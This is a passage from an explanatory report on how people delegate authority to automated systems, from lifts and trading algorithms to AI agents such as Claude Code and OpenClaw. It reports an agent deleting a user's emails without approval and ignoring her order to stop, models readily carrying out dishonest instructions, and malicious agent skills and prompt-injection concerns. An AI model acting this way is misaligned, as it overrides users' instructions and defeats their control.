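where *h* is the human rate of injury crashes per mile, *w* is Waymo's rate and *M* is the distance driven. An estimate of 841 implies a gap of about 3.1 crashes per million miles. Nobody can observe a crash that did not happen, so the result depends on how well the benchmark matches the streets and conditions in which the cars drove, and Waymo made that comparison itself. The distance is long enough to compare injuries but still short for comparing deaths. US drivers are involved in crashes that kill about 1.2 people per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have only about three deaths over the same distance.

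Waymo still faces scrutiny over single incidents despite its good average safety record. Federal regulators opened investigations in January 2026 after one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica (Claims Journal, 2026). Waymo said the car had braked from 17 miles per hour to about 6 before the collision.

Two of Waymo's rivals stopped developing robotaxis after similar scrutiny. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona, while the employee assigned to watch the road looked at a phone. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020. In October 2023 a car driven by a person knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month and accused the company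 of withholding information about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.

"AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares these companies and Tesla and argues that their safety practices caused much of the difference in their success. Cruise's case supports that argument well, because losing its permits directly stopped its business. Uber's case is less clear, since the company was also losing a great deal of money when it sold its self-driving unit. Riders did not make these decisions. A regulator withdrew Cruise's authority to drive on public roads and let Waymo keep operating.

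The crashes also raised the question of who should pay damages or face charges. Prosecutors in Arizona found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the employee in the car later pleaded guilty to endangerment. A robotaxi has no employee in the driver's seat, so the company that runs it is responsible for the driving. This gives passengers, other road users and insurers a clear party to claim against.

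### Automated trading

Trading firms accepted automation faster because they needed agreement from few other people. A firm could test a program on past prices, try it with a small sum and keep any profits. Floor traders objected, but they could not stop customers from sending orders to cheaper electronic markets. By 2010, high-frequency firms, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, accounted for about half or more of US share trading.

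On 6 May 2010, bad news about European government debt had already pushed US markets down. At about 2:32 p.m. an investment firm began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth more than $4 billion, that tracked the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that its algorithm aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no regard to price or time. If *V* is the volume in a given minute, the rule was

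*sales in the next minute = 0.09 × V*

The algorithm sold contracts at 9% of trading volume, so it would sell 900 if the volume was 10,000 and 3,600 if it was 40,000. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the volume, which made the algorithm sell faster, but it did not bring in buyers who wanted to keep the contracts.

The order took about 20 minutes. According to the regulators' final report, the same firm had once taken more than five hours to sell a position of that size, using manual trading and algorithms that considered price and time. In the 2010 sale, people decided what to sell but left the pace to a rule that did not account for price or time. Bart Chilton, a commissioner of the US futures regulator, stressed in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was no single culprit, since buyers were already scarce when the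 sale began.

The Dow Jones share index fell by nearly 1,000 points during the day, and about $1 trillion in market value briefly disappeared, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Some shares traded for one cent. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the futures and securities regulators (CFTC and SEC), reports that an automatic safeguard on the futures exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m. When trading resumed, the price rose. The exchanges later cancelled trades at prices 60% or more away from the 2:40 p.m. level, which reversed some of the damage.

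Within five weeks, on 10 June, the SEC (2010) announced that trading in any S&P 500 share would pause for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. Older circuit breakers covered the whole market, but the fall had not been large enough to trigger them. In September the SEC extended the new pauses to about 1,000 large companies and some funds. In May 2012 it approved a plan to replace these pauses, at first for a one-year trial (Nazareth, Citera and colleagues, 2012, *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Plan and Circuit Breakers Approved*). The plan would prevent trades outside a moving band of prices.

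Regulators used these rules to limit how far prices could move before the machines had to stop. Within those limits, the machines could trade without a person approving their orders. Requiring approval would have removed the speed that made automation profitable.

The limits did not protect firms from their own software. In August 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders and lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Knight needed a rescue and soon merged with a competitor. Other firms tightened their controls but kept automating because each still expected to profit from it.

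### Airliners and the second pilot

Autopilots fly most of a typical airline route. Pilots usually take off by hand, engage the autopilot soon afterwards and disengage it shortly before landing. Some aircraft can also land themselves on suitably equipped runways.

Automation has reduced the number of people in the cockpit. A long-distance airliner in the early 1950s might have carried two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Better instruments replaced the navigator and the radio operator. The main US pilots' union fought to keep a third crew member in new jets, but a presidential task force concluded in 1981 that two pilots could fly them safely. The flight engineer's job then gradually disappeared.

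Manufacturers have since proposed going further. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) studied a plan in which one pilot would fly during the cruise while the other slept, and flights with only one pilot from take-off to landing. It asked whether each would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls.

In June 2025, EASA's report found that equal safety with one pilot at the controls "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" in current cockpits (quoted in AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-pilot Operations Research*, 2025). A lone pilot might fall ill, become tired or doze off, and would have nobody to catch mistakes. The study could not show equal safety even when the second pilot was on board and took part in take-off and landing, according to AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025).

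That headline overstates EASA's finding, which did not rule out single-pilot flights forever. Flying's *EASA Pauses Single-Pilot Research* says that progress depends on "smart cockpits" that automate more functions and monitor the pilot, and on more research into fatigue and sudden illness. Flyer reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, welcomed the finding. Its members have jobs at stake, but the study came from a research group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre.

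Airliners with two pilots are so safe that a safety record for flights with one would take a very long time to build. If the chance of a fatal accident is *p* per flight, the chance of *N* flights without one is about *e^(−pN)*. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than *p*, an airline would need about

*N = 3/p*

flights without a fatal accident. Suppose two-pilot flights have one fatal accident in every five million. An airline would then need 15 million accident-free flights with one pilot to show from experience alone that they were no more dangerous. At 1,000 flights a day, that would take 41 years. Regulators have to rely on indirect evidence, such as simulator trials, and cannot let airlines gather direct evidence on passengers without first accepting the risk.

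### Routine control and final command

In all four cases a machine took over routine control, while people kept some power to stop or overrule it.

| | Time from workable machine to wide use | What the machine controls | Who can stop or overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts | About 10 to 20 years in busy buildings, longer if early models count | Travel, stopping and doors | Passengers, with a stop button; the building's managers |
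| Robotaxis | Still spreading; Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in 2020 | Driving | Passengers, who can ask to stop; the company; regulators |
| Share trading | About a decade | Timing and size of orders | The firm's staff; exchanges, through automatic pauses |
| Airliners | Decades for autopilots; one-pilot flights not accepted | Course, height and speed for most of the flight | The captain, with a second pilot |

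Wages help explain why automation replaced lift operators but not pilots. Suppose a taxi driver earns $20 an hour and carries one passenger, while a co-pilot costs $150 an hour on an aircraft with 150 passengers. Removing the driver could save the passenger $20 an hour, but removing the co-pilot would save each passenger only $1. Airline passengers therefore have little reason to accept even a small extra risk.

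A safety record persuades people only if failures are common enough to measure how often they happen. Injury crashes are frequent enough for Waymo to compare its cars with human drivers after a few years, while an airline would need decades of crash data for a similar comparison. An AI agent that files expense claims could build up a useful record of small mistakes within weeks, but that record would be little help in judging the risk of a rare error that emptied a bank account.

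People could also withdraw a machine's authority quickly. A building manager could bring back the elevator operator, California could suspend a robotaxi permit, and a pilot can switch off the autopilot by pressing a button. Harm already done was often permanent, although stock exchange officials could cancel the worst trades. It also helped that an identifiable person or company would bear the cost of a failure, whether a building's owner, a robotaxi company, a trading firm or an airline.

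However, these machines all had narrow jobs. A lift that people let run for years without approving each trip could only move between floors. An AI agent with broad authority would act in many areas, and good results in one may be poor evidence about another. A company that has watched an agent pay invoices correctly for a year has learned little about how it would negotiate a lease. The history of automation is therefore better evidence that people will stop approving each step of a familiar task than that they will hand over many kinds of task at once.

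Many people seem to want a machine to do the routine work while a person stays in charge. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers' preferences shifted towards cars that steer and control their speed while the driver supervises. But supervising a machine that rarely fails is difficult. The employee in Uber's test car had final command but was not watching the road. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft and never recovered. All 228 people on board died. In the Flash Crash, a five-second pause halted the fall in futures prices, which was too little time for a person to judge the situation. A separate machine triggered the pause, following a rule that people had written in advance.

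## How people decide whether to hand a task to a machine

Researchers cannot easily use the history of automation to separate the effect of people's feelings about a machine from the effects of its price, its quality and the law. Experiments let them change one thing at a time, such as whether people have seen the machine make a mistake. Most of this research concerns algorithms that give advice or forecasts, but several studies in 2026 looked at AI agents that act.

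### Algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to choose a person's judgement over an algorithm's more accurate one. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) showed in five experiments that people become more averse to an algorithm after watching it work.

In the first experiment, 361 participants played admissions officers at a business school and predicted how real applicants had later ranked among their classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's forecasts along with the correct answers. Others made 15 forecasts themselves and saw how they had done, a third group did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for ten more applicants. Each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned $1.

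The model was the better choice in every experiment. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the admissions task and 90–97% larger in a second task, which was to rank US states by number of airline passengers. But participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it. Among those who had seen both the model's results and a person's, 83% had seen the model do better. Pride in their own work cannot fully explain this, because the effect also appeared when participants chose between the model and a stranger.

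The size of the effect varied a lot. A common measure for a yes-or-no choice is

*φ = √(χ²/N)*

where *χ²* is the test statistic, *N* is the number of people compared, and *φ* runs from 0 (no association) to 1. The published tests compare people who had seen both forecasters with people who had not seen the model. They imply a *φ* of about 0.38 in the first experiment, 0.23 when the alternative was a stranger, and 0.12 and 0.15 in the two airline experiments. Aversion was therefore weakest where the model's lead was largest, although the airline experiments also used different participants and pay.

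Unrealistic expectations probably contributed. In one airline experiment, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked six correctly. They also overestimated themselves, expecting about 17 correct answers when people averaged about two. Still, people reliably lost confidence in the model after seeing its mistakes, but usually not in a person after seeing that person's larger mistakes.

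### The effect of a little control

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a 2018 paper by the same researchers, described a way to reduce the aversion. In one experiment, they told 288 participants that a model's predictions of students' test scores were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose to use it, compared with 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

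Another experiment, with 816 people, tested how much control people needed in order to choose a model's forecasts. When participants could not change the forecasts, 47% chose the model. The share was 71% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 71% when the limit was 5, and 68% when it was 2. Participants with the 2-percentile limit moved the forecasts by 1.33 percentiles on average.

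Accuracy improved in both experiments because more people used the model. In a version of the airline task, participants who could completely overrule 10 of the model's 20 forecasts chose the model more often than people who could not change its forecasts, but were no more accurate overall.

An adjustment of two percentiles hardly matters when the model is typically wrong by 17.5. These participants' control was mostly nominal, but it was enough to get many of them to use the model. An approval button could likewise persuade people to use an AI agent they would otherwise refuse, even if they rarely read what they approve.

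### Algorithm appreciation

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people often prefer an algorithm's advice to other people's. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave everyone the same advice of 163 pounds (he weighed 164), and let them revise their guesses. Some participants read that the advice came from an algorithm, others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged those earlier guesses.

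The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

*weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)*

A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The average was 0.45 for advice from the algorithm and 0.30 for advice from other people. Someone whose first guess was 143 pounds would have revised it to 152 if the advice came from the algorithm and to 149 if the same advice came from other people.

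The pattern also appeared in less mathematical tasks. When 215 people forecast the chart positions of songs, the averages were 0.37 for the algorithm and 0.21 for people. When 286 people predicted how attractive one stranger would find another, the averages were 0.38 and 0.26. The difference was a little under half a standard deviation in both the weight and attraction experiments, a moderate effect. On average, the 119 researchers in the field who predicted the results of the attraction experiment expected people to favour human advice.

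However, participants moved their answers less than halfway towards advice that was almost exactly right. They discounted the algorithm's advice, though less than they discounted advice from other people.

The findings of algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation are compatible. Participants in the appreciation experiments never saw the algorithm fail, and people in the 2015 experiments who had not seen the model fail also tended to choose it over a human forecaster. Logg and colleagues also found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

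These findings suggest that a small business owner who would otherwise pay an accountant may readily let an AI agent do the accounts. An accountant who has seen the same agent misclassify an invoice, and who can rely on their own judgement instead, may refuse to use it.

### Motivation, difficulty, risk and trust

Willingness to delegate also depends on the task. In *Ask Not What AI Can Do, But What AI Should Do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) proposed four factors that affect this willingness and surveyed people about 100 tasks. The table applies the factors to two pieces of office writing.

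| Factor | Filing a routine expense claim | Writing a condolence letter to a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation: does the person value doing it themselves? | Rarely | Usually, since the letter matters partly because the sender took the trouble to write it |
| Difficulty: how much effort and skill does it take? | Tedious, but needs little skill | Short, but hard to word well |
| Risk: what could go wrong, and who would answer for it? | A wrong amount, which the accounts department can correct | A false or clumsy remark to a grieving person, for which the sender would answer |
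| Trust: can the machine do it, and does it serve the person's aims? | Easy to check against receipts | It may write fluently but know little about the relationship |

A more reliable agent would make both tasks less risky and so easier to hand over, but it would do much less to change the motivation for writing the letter. People could therefore keep refusing to delegate some tasks however capable agents become, but these are tasks they want to do themselves, which is not true of much paid work.

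Lubars and Tan found that people rarely wanted full AI control and strongly preferred to have a person lead and the machine assist. Trust was the factor most closely associated with their willingness to delegate.

### What people want from agents

A larger survey about AI agents also found that trust mattered most. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults who had used AI how much of a task an AI should do. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, and each person judged one task from each area, giving 2,601 answers. Respondents chose "the entire amount" in 15% of cases and "none" in 16%. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average was highest for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) and lowest for mental health and emotional support (1.51).

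Each extra point of trust, on a five-point scale, was associated with 0.47 points more desired automation, after adjustment for the other factors in the survey. Worry that life would become less fulfilling had a much weaker association, with 0.08 points less desired automation. Concern about privacy had no clear association of its own. These are correlations between answers to the same questionnaire, so some people may have reported more trust because they already wanted the task automated.

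Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people want "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps the final say. Some written answers fit that description well, such as one from a respondent who wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask before confirming one. But only 8.8% of the usable written answers explicitly asked for review, approval or another form of control, while 48% asked the AI to carry out the task or produce the finished result. Respondents may have taken oversight for granted or not thought about it.

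People who watch an agent act can feel more strongly. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The students gave it five tasks and rated each on five-point scales. One task was to write and send an email to a professor using a test account, and OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the students first.

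Students' trust in the agent averaged 3.10 for the email and between 3.80 and 3.95 for the other four tasks. Their desire for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65 for the email and at most 2.85 for the other tasks. The seriousness of a mistake did not explain this difference. Checking which version of an assignment to submit had higher stakes than the email, but students could verify the answer before using it, and their desire to be asked first averaged only 2.40. The effect size for that comparison was large (*r* = 0.77).

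Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for the students' dissatisfaction that an agent acted without authorisation, even though it did the work competently. One student had told OpenClaw to send the email and still thought it should have stopped for a review. The email task also had the lowest success rating, 3.70 compared with at least 4.30 for the other tasks, so some of the lost trust may reflect weaker work. The study had only one such task and 20 students, so it cannot separate the effect of an action being irreversible from the effect of a message reaching someone else.

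Communication was among the areas survey respondents most wanted to automate, but sending an email was the action students most wanted to control. The survey respondents were imagining an agent, while the students had just seen one send a message in their name. A survey taken before people use agents could therefore overstate how much authority they will be comfortable granting.

### What people do when an agent is available

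Behaviour followed risk less closely in *Delegating or Doing?* by Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026). They gave 73 undergraduates 16 small tasks in a web application for managing posts and user accounts. One group had only the ordinary interface, one could also ask an AI assistant to do the work, and one was told to rely on the assistant as much as possible.

Students with an assistant sent it an average of 0.39 messages per deletion task and 0.25 per update task. The differences between task types were not statistically significant, so there was no sign that students kept the riskier operations for themselves. Differences between individuals accounted for about half of the variation in use. Some students hardly used the assistant even when told to rely on it.

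The application existed only for the experiment, so students faced no consequences for deleting the wrong account. Dizon and colleagues also point out that a count of messages cannot distinguish careful from careless use. Still, their result is a reason not to assume that users will withhold dangerous permissions without being prompted to think about them.

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people would delegate when it could earn them money. Its 243 participants played three bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. The same language model offered a different kind of help in each game. As an Advisor it suggested a move, which the player could change. As a Coach it commented on the player's own plan. As a Delegate it made the move, and the player could not veto it. Players decided at every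 turn whether to use the help.

When asked which they would choose for another game, 44% of players named the Advisor, 19% the Delegate and 15% the Coach, while 21% wanted none of them. Players made offers without AI help in 45–57% of turns, depending on the game. When they asked the Advisor for an offer, they changed its suggestion 29% of the time, more often making the trade smaller than larger.

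Groups with access to the Delegate did best. They scored 0.084, or about 16%, higher than the 0.537 achieved by groups without AI, on a scale where 1 is the greatest possible gain from trade. The evidence for this improvement is only suggestive, because the *p*-value rose from 0.033 to 0.10 after correcting for multiple comparisons, and the groups without AI came from an earlier study. Access to the Advisor or Coach brought no clear gain.

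Preferring the Advisor may have been rational, since Zhu and colleagues did not tell players that the model was better at the game than people. Far fewer players named the Delegate as their favourite, but players used it for 48.5% of their offers, only slightly less than the Advisor's 54.9%. Each use handed over a single move, and the player could take back control on the next turn. People who dislike full delegation in principle may still accept it in small steps.

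### Distance from a dishonest act

Some people may value delegation because it separates them from what the machine does. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people earned more by reporting higher die rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they wrote explicit rules for a machine to do the reporting, about three-quarters were honest. When they only had to set the machine a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, 12–16% were honest.

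In the die-roll task, a machine could raise profit only by misreporting the rolls. Setting a goal let participants benefit from the lie without spelling it out. The effect appeared whether delegation was compulsory or voluntary, so the experiments are more direct evidence that delegation weakens restraint than that people delegate in order to cheat, though they make that motive plausible. A sales manager who would not tell an employee to mislead customers might tell an agent to maximise renewals and avoid asking how. Köbis and colleagues also found that language models were much more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions.

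### Over-reliance

Over-reliance, the opposite error to algorithm aversion, means following a machine more, or checking it less, than its accuracy justifies. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task with gauges to watch, and gave some of them a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, those students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, they took it 65% of the time, even though the gauges showed it was wrong.

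Warning people that an AI makes mistakes may not be enough to help them catch those mistakes. Pochampally and colleagues cite a study by Virk and Liu in which non-programmers often missed critical flaws in an AI's analysis of code, even after such a warning. Wheeler and colleagues cite research in which explanations led people to accept more of an AI's recommendations, including wrong ones, without making their decisions more accurate.

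The same person can make both errors. An accountant might reject an agent after one visible mistake, adopt a better version a year later, and stop reading its work after months without a problem. Aversion affects whether people grant authority, while over-reliance reduces their effective control afterwards. Even if distrust of AI agents is widespread, the people who use them may not supervise them well.

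### From a short experiment to a lasting permission

Participants in these experiments handed over a set of forecasts, a move in a game or a few computer tasks, usually in an hour or less. None were asked to give an agent broad authority, so the results are better evidence about what makes people more or less willing to delegate than about how many people eventually will. The effect of giving people a little control is among the better-supported findings, since it appeared in three experiments with more than 2,100 participants in total.

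Low stakes can bias the results in either direction, because they make it easier both to hand over a task and to refuse help. In the first algorithm aversion experiment, participants would have earned an average of $1.78 from the model's forecasts and $1.38 from their own. Many people would give up 40 cents to rely on their own judgement, but a company that lost a similar share of its income would have a strong reason to reconsider.

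The experiments also mostly left out the main attraction of delegation, which is that it saves work. In the forecasting studies, participants who chose the model still had to enter their own forecasts. The students with an AI assistant clicked less but finished no faster. Real users may accept an agent they do not fully trust if it saves them several hours a week.

Long use gives people more chances to see a machine fail. If an agent makes a noticeable mistake in a fraction *p* of tasks, and mistakes are independent, the chance that its user sees at least one in *n* tasks is

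*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of tasks, the chance that a user has encountered at least one is about 10% after ten tasks and 87% after 200. Almost every regular user would eventually see the kind of error that put participants off the forecasting model, but would also see many successes. Short experiments cannot show whether the errors or the successes affect trust more, though logs of real agent use can help.

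Companies that sell agents can also change the conditions that make people reluctant. Wharton and Science Says' *The Wharton Blueprint for AI Agent Adoption* (2026), a guide for businesses, recommends agents that require approvals and clearly show users how to pause or reverse an action. It also suggests encouraging use by drawing attention to full inboxes and approaching deadlines. An approval requirement limits an agent's authority at first, but it may attract users who later turn the requirement off.

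In these studies, researchers drew participants' attention to the choice just before they decided whether to delegate. A standing permission, such as "Always allow" for sending email, takes only one decision, so a person who would refuse on most days could still give an agent lasting authority on a busy day.

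## What individual users let their agents do

The experiments on delegation were short, but some people have now used agents every day for months. Programmers were the first to do so in large numbers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the most detailed account of their behaviour. The company followed sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, from start to finish. It also sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a program or sending a message) made by agents that customers had built on its models. Claude classified the records because privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting them directly.

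### From approving each step to watching the whole

At the time of the study, Claude Code required users to approve each action by default, but they could turn on full auto-approval instead. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience did this in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among those who had reached 750 sessions.

Interruptions also rose with experience. Anthropic counted them per turn, which lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. If a session has ten turns and interruptions are independent, the chance of at least one interruption is 40% for the newer user and 61% for the experienced one.

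Automatic approvals and interruptions can both rise as users gain experience, because experienced users check the agent's work at a different point. A newcomer fixing a bug approves each action in turn (opening a file, editing it, running a test) and can refuse a bad edit before it happens, so there is little to interrupt. An experienced user lets all three steps go ahead, watches the output and stops the agent if it starts changing the wrong file.

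Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still actively monitoring the agent, but the reasons for interrupting only partly support this. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user had received enough help. An interruption shows that the user was watching, but not that they would have noticed a harmful command. Once users stop seeing approval prompts, they may also interrupt to make some corrections they would previously have made at the prompt, so they could be checking less overall while interrupting more.

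Auto-approval may also have grown because cautious users left. Imagine 100 newcomers, of whom 20 always auto-approve and 80 never do. If 50 of the cautious users stop using the agent and everyone else stays, the share who auto-approve rises from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their behaviour. The study covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and came out five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users probably differ from people who tried the agent twice. Growing trust probably explains some of the increase, but the published curve cannot show how much.

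### Longer runs and riskier actions

The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than users give them, a gap it calls a deployment overhang.

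The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests two reasons. The number of users doubled by mid-February, and the newcomers may have changed the mix of users. People may also have returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. Running time is also only a rough measure of authority, because it doesn't measure what the agent is allowed to do.

Anthropic's own staff intervened 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Over the same period, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so they may have intervened less because less went wrong.

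The wider sample of tool calls included few dangerous actions. About 73% of calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, though the true figure is probably lower because Claude tended to overestimate human involvement. Agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, made 80% of the calls. Only 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions in a sample of just under a million, although some of them may have been tests.

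People were less involved when the task was harder. They were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them. Claude partly compensated by stopping to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but a misaligned model might not ask when it mattered.

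Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls, and it is unusually easy to supervise because a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. A client may need a lawyer to find a mistake in a contract drafted by an agent, so the habit of delegating to agents may spread slowly from programming to law, medicine or finance.

Since 14 August 2026, Claude Code has used auto mode by default for individual subscribers and small teams, while enterprise customers have to opt in. In auto mode, an automated check replaces most approval prompts. In announcing the change, Anthropic reported a test in which people caught a disguised dangerous command 13.6% of the time and the automated check caught 89%. It also reported serious unintended harm in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Users may have kept manual approval for riskier work, which would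 exaggerate that difference.

The software developer Simon Willison agreed that people who must click "OK" every few steps stop reading the requests, but pointed out that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He was more worried about prompt injection than about accidents. The new default also makes later usage figures harder to interpret. Until August, users who let Claude Code work without approvals had chosen to do so, but now many of them will just have kept the default setting.

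### OpenClaw

Some people gave an agent much broader authority as soon as they could. OpenClaw is the open-source agent that the computer science students in the delegation experiment used. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot, and it became famous in late January 2026. It runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, keeps notes between sessions, and checks for work at regular intervals. Enthusiasts connected it to their email, calendars, files and web browsers, and some bought a separate computer so that it could run day and night.

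More than 100,000 people starred OpenClaw on GitHub, a site for sharing code, within weeks of it becoming famous. A star is only a bookmark, and other counts were even less reliable. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that grew up around OpenClaw, advertised 1.5 million registered agents, but the security firm Wiz got into its unprotected database and found that about 17,000 people owned them.

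Security problems appeared quickly. Thousands of users left their installations reachable from the open internet. Others installed add-ons, called skills, from a public directory with little vetting. Koi Security examined 2,857 of these skills and found that 341 (about 12%) were malicious, many of them designed to steal passwords and cryptocurrency.

The best-known accident happened in February to Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta. She asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and told it not to act without her approval. It began deleting them anyway and kept going when she messaged it from her phone to stop, so she ran to her computer to shut it down. Yue had tried the agent for weeks on a small test inbox, where it behaved well. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to compress its record of the conversation, which lost her instruction to wait for approval.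 Although she knew more about the risk than almost any other user, the good results on an easier version of the task misled her.

It is hard to establish whether most people kept using OpenClaw, because it runs on private machines and a GitHub star remains after its owner uninstalls the program. The episode is good evidence that tens of thousands of technically minded people will accept serious, well-publicised risks for an agent they find useful or exciting. Installing OpenClaw took some skill, so the episode is poor evidence about everyone else. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026 to work on personal agents, and large companies began to offer similar assistants that required no technical knowledge.

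### Agents that book and buy

OpenAI had already tried to sell a general agent to the public. ChatGPT Agent, launched in July 2025, could operate a web browser to build a financial model or buy the ingredients for a dinner party. According to The Information's *What Went Wrong With OpenAI's Year of Agents?*, the agent peaked at about four million weekly users, or 11% of paying subscribers. A few months later it had fewer than one million. OpenAI had hoped that 10% of all weekly ChatGPT users, or 68 million people, would use it.

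The Information's source said people did not know what to do with a general-purpose agent that used a browser. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* adds that the agent was slow and unreliable, that it had security problems, and that some subscribers did not know about it. OpenAI turned to specialised agents, such as one that recommends products.

OpenAI's Instant Checkout let people buy a product without leaving ChatGPT. Walmart offered about 200,000 items through it from November 2025. Customers who could pay inside ChatGPT completed a purchase a third as often as those who had to click through to Walmart's website, according to Search Engine Land. Walmart executive Daniel Danker, who gave the figure to WIRED in March 2026, called the experience "unsatisfying".

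OpenAI scaled back Instant Checkout that month. OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) says the feature had not been flexible enough, and that merchants would use their own checkouts while the company focused on helping people find products. Modern Retail (2026) gives another reason, citing earlier reporting that OpenAI staff had noticed people researching products in ChatGPT but not buying them there.

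Few shops had taken part. Shopify supplies software to a very large number of online shops, but its president said only about a dozen were using the AI tools, TechRound reports. A shortage of products can't explain Walmart's result, though, because Walmart offered plenty. Its replacement for Instant Checkout lets customers link their Walmart accounts, use loyalty benefits and pay through Walmart, which suggests that the original lacked conveniences they were used to.

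Instant Checkout's failure is weak evidence about whether people will let an agent spend money unsupervised, because buyers still confirmed the delivery details and payment themselves. It changed where they placed the order, and many customers preferred to buy where they had before. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) concluded that by March 2026, AI mostly influenced what people decided to buy, not where they paid for it.

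Meta made a larger attempt in September 2026 with Muse, a free personal agent. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as an assistant that "proactively helps people meet their goals", and ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) reports that it can order groceries or call customer service for a user. Within weeks, more than three million people were prompting it at least once a week, according to internal data described in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*.

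Muse can pay through Link, a digital wallet run by the payments company Stripe. The user approves each purchase in the chat, and Muse does not hold the card details (FinWave Japan, *Stripeのデジタルウォレット「Link」、MetaのAI「Muse」の代理決済に対応*, 2026). Users therefore delegate the search and the paperwork but still decide whether to pay. OpenAI went further in November with a wallet that lets agents complete payments within limits the customer sets in advance.

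The first big test came over the Black Friday weekend, from 27 to 30 November, when Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by AI agents, according to New York Times figures quoted in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). Over the same days in 2025, Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds, roughly 2,000 times as much. If the average agent order was $100, a guess made only to show the scale, agents placed about 200,000 orders, far fewer than the number of people who used Muse alone each week.

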